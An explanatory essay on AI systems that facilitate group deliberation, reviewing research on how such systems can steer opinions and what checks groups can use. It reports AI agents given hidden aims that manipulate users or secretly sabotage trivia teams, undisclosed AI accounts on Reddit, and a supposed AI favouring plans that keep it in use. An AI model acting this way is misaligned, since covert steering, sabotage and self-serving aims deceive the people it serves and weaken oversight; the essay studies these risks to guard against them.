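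Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that groups in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Either the discussions led separate groups to similar conclusions, or the AI leaned one way. The researchers found no significant link between the side the AI's statement favoured and the way opinions moved (p = .15). This is somewhat reassuring, but the test would miss a statement that took a balanced position while leaving out somebody's best argument.

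*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises criticisms of the system. Volpe argues that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández objects that the training data, the target and the voting rule each contain a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI that strengthens the human relationships in democratic participation. A system of private messages does little to build those relationships.

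The 2024 paper already partly answered Volpe by pointing out that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they stand. Palomo Hernández's objection is harder to answer, because somebody has to choose the voting rule.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that unfairness can enter at each stage. The original system avoided exact repeats among its candidate statements but did nothing else to make them represent a range of views. Its predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If it can't predict Marek's ranking better than chance, he has no real vote in the simulated election. The researchers suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

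They also propose a way to include 1,000 residents by dividing them into 100 virtual tables of ten and merging the tables' statements in stages. People could inspect every stage, but a point that drops out at the first table will probably never reach the second.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate for people, because reading and writing take so much time. This would also leave fewer people able to notice what a summary had left out. Another Google DeepMind experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), used an AI to help people examine their own views. This improved the quality of deliberation without changing opinions disproportionately, but the researchers warn that even a carefully designed "neutral" AI could steer people without their noticing.

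### Where the steering comes from

| Source | What it might look like at the library | Evidence from groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| A concealed instruction | Tom's building firm supplied the AI and told it to favour extra work | Experiments with hidden aims |
| A bias nobody intended | The AI keeps restating the most extreme figure | The charity experiment |
| An aim of the model's own | The AI favours plans that would keep it in use | None in these studies |

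People can follow an AI that has a concealed instruction. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, the agent Lisa pushed a preference that the researchers had given it. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant that secretly worked against them from the eleventh round. Average scores fell under both versions of the attack, but only one drop was statistically significant. The teams gradually gave the AI's answers less weight, but by then it had already made them lose points. They also saw the correct answer after every round, whereas the library group will never find out how the other opening date would have turned out.

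Neither experiment shows how often groups detect a hidden aim. The nearest figures come from conversations with one user at a time. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial or emotional decisions with agents that had hidden incentives. Depending on the agent, 13 or 29 percent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the financial conversations, and 8 or 10 percent did in the emotional ones. Nobody had asked them about motives, so more may have been suspicious. Still, at least three quarters found each manipulative agent helpful.

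The charity experiment is the best evidence from groups that an AI can introduce bias unintentionally. The vocabulary that Chen and colleagues' agents spread is another example. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with one user. An AI without persuasive instructions shifted opinions by 0.37 on the study's scale, while two versions that took opposite stances shifted them by 0.38 and 0.96. So leaving out instructions to persuade doesn't make an AI neutral.

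There is no comparable evidence for a model pursuing its own aim. Lisa and the trivia assistant got their aims from researchers, so they show only what an AI with its own aim might achieve. Researchers can test an assigned aim by hiding the instruction and seeing whether people notice, but a model's own aim is harder to test because they can't assign it.

To the people in the conversation, all three would look the same, with one option getting more time or a kinder description. They call for different checks. Reading the AI's full instructions would expose steering by the builder, and repeated tests can reveal a consistent bias. Neither check would reliably expose an aim that affected the AI only when a real decision was at stake.

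### Knowing that it is an AI

People can't take an AI's influence into account if they think it is a human colleague, and they are poor at telling AI from humans in text. The 786 participants in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* correctly labelled 31.7 percent of their undisclosed AI teammates as AI, but they also gave that label to 27.6 percent of the humans. If half of all teammates were AI, an "AI" label would be right only about 53 percent of the time. Participants relied on unreliable signs such as speed, fluency and scripted-sounding replies. Software could tell the two apart very accurately from the same conversations.

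Secrecy also makes people doubt one another. In online discussions run by Chakraborty and colleagues, 61 percent of respondents whose discussions included no AI believed afterward that one had taken part. The figure was hardly higher among respondents whose discussions did include AI agents.

People get a little better at spotting an AI with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students voted on which player in a group game was the AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about 21 percent with each round and were about 51 percent higher on the second day. But these students were looking for an AI, which people in an ordinary meeting have no reason to do.

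*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes a University of Zurich experiment in which researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge, between November 2024 and March 2025. Users and moderators objected to the covert accounts, the invented identities and the profiling of users without consent, but by then the experiment was over.

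A label like the one on Koala's messages would prevent this kind of deception, but it wouldn't reveal what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI that sabotaged the trivia teams lowered their scores even though the teams knew it was an AI.

### What a group can do about it

If the group can read the developer's instructions, it should also be able to read any that a supplier or a member has added. This would expose the building firm's instruction if the published version is complete. It probably wouldn't have helped the charity groups, because nobody had set out to favour a cause. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* calls for audits as well as open prompts.

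The AI should make clear that its plan for running the discussion is only a proposal: "I suggest we settle the children's room before the date. Would anyone prefer a different order?" *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) suggests that an AI host may work badly if people have no clear way to overrule it. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, given how rarely people sent Lisa away. It may be enough for the order of small items, but the AI should wait for somebody to agree aloud before closing a discussion.

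Having people check summaries of their own views has the best evidence behind it. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's revised statements to the first ones 64 to 68 percent of the time. In a separate test, people ranked statements that used their criticisms above statements shown at the same stage that didn't. The AI should ask each person whether it has their point right, because "Is everyone happy with that?" makes it easy to agree without checking. In a short meeting, it needs to do this only before a decision.

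Each summary could also come with a list of what it leaves out. For the first library summary, the list would include "Most visitors come for the children's room", and Ruth could then raise that point again. The AI might leave something off this list too, so separate software could mark every remark that the summary doesn't cover. None of these studies tested such a list.

Randomising the order of votes stops anyone from choosing it, but the result is still arbitrary. In the library's cycle, each option would win a third of the time. The AI would do better to ask everyone for a full ranking, compare every pair of options and tell the group that its preferences form a cycle. The three people could then look for a compromise or agree on a tie-break. Rotation is more useful for routine choices, such as whose proposal the AI describes first, because any advantage goes to different people at different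 meetings.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in conversations with one user. Such an interface could help against an AI that pressures people, but it would probably miss a summary that is accurate but omits one point.

### Every chair sets an agenda

People do all this too. Ruth also has to start with one item and end with another, and she has a stake in the result. No order is neutral, and every summary leaves something out. Parisi and colleagues didn't compare the AI with human facilitators, so their experiment can't show whether an AI steers more than a person would. In the *Science* experiment, outside raters thought human mediators were more likely than the AI to put their own opinions into the group's statement.

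So we should expect the AI to do at least as well as a reasonable human chair, but not to be perfectly neutral. Its influence does differ from Ruth's in ways that justify extra checks. Her colleagues know what she wants and can allow for it, while an AI that seems impartial may get less scrutiny. Human chairs also lean in different directions, so some of their biases cancel out across many meetings, but if thousands of groups use the same model, a lean of a few points could push all of them the same way.

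On the other hand, a developer can run an AI through the same discussion a thousand times with the options in a different order, which nobody could do with Ruth. Four people at a library can't run that test, so the company that sells them the AI should do it and publish the results. The company can use simulated discussions to find out whether the AI's summaries lean one way, but it needs trials with real groups to measure how far people follow those summaries.
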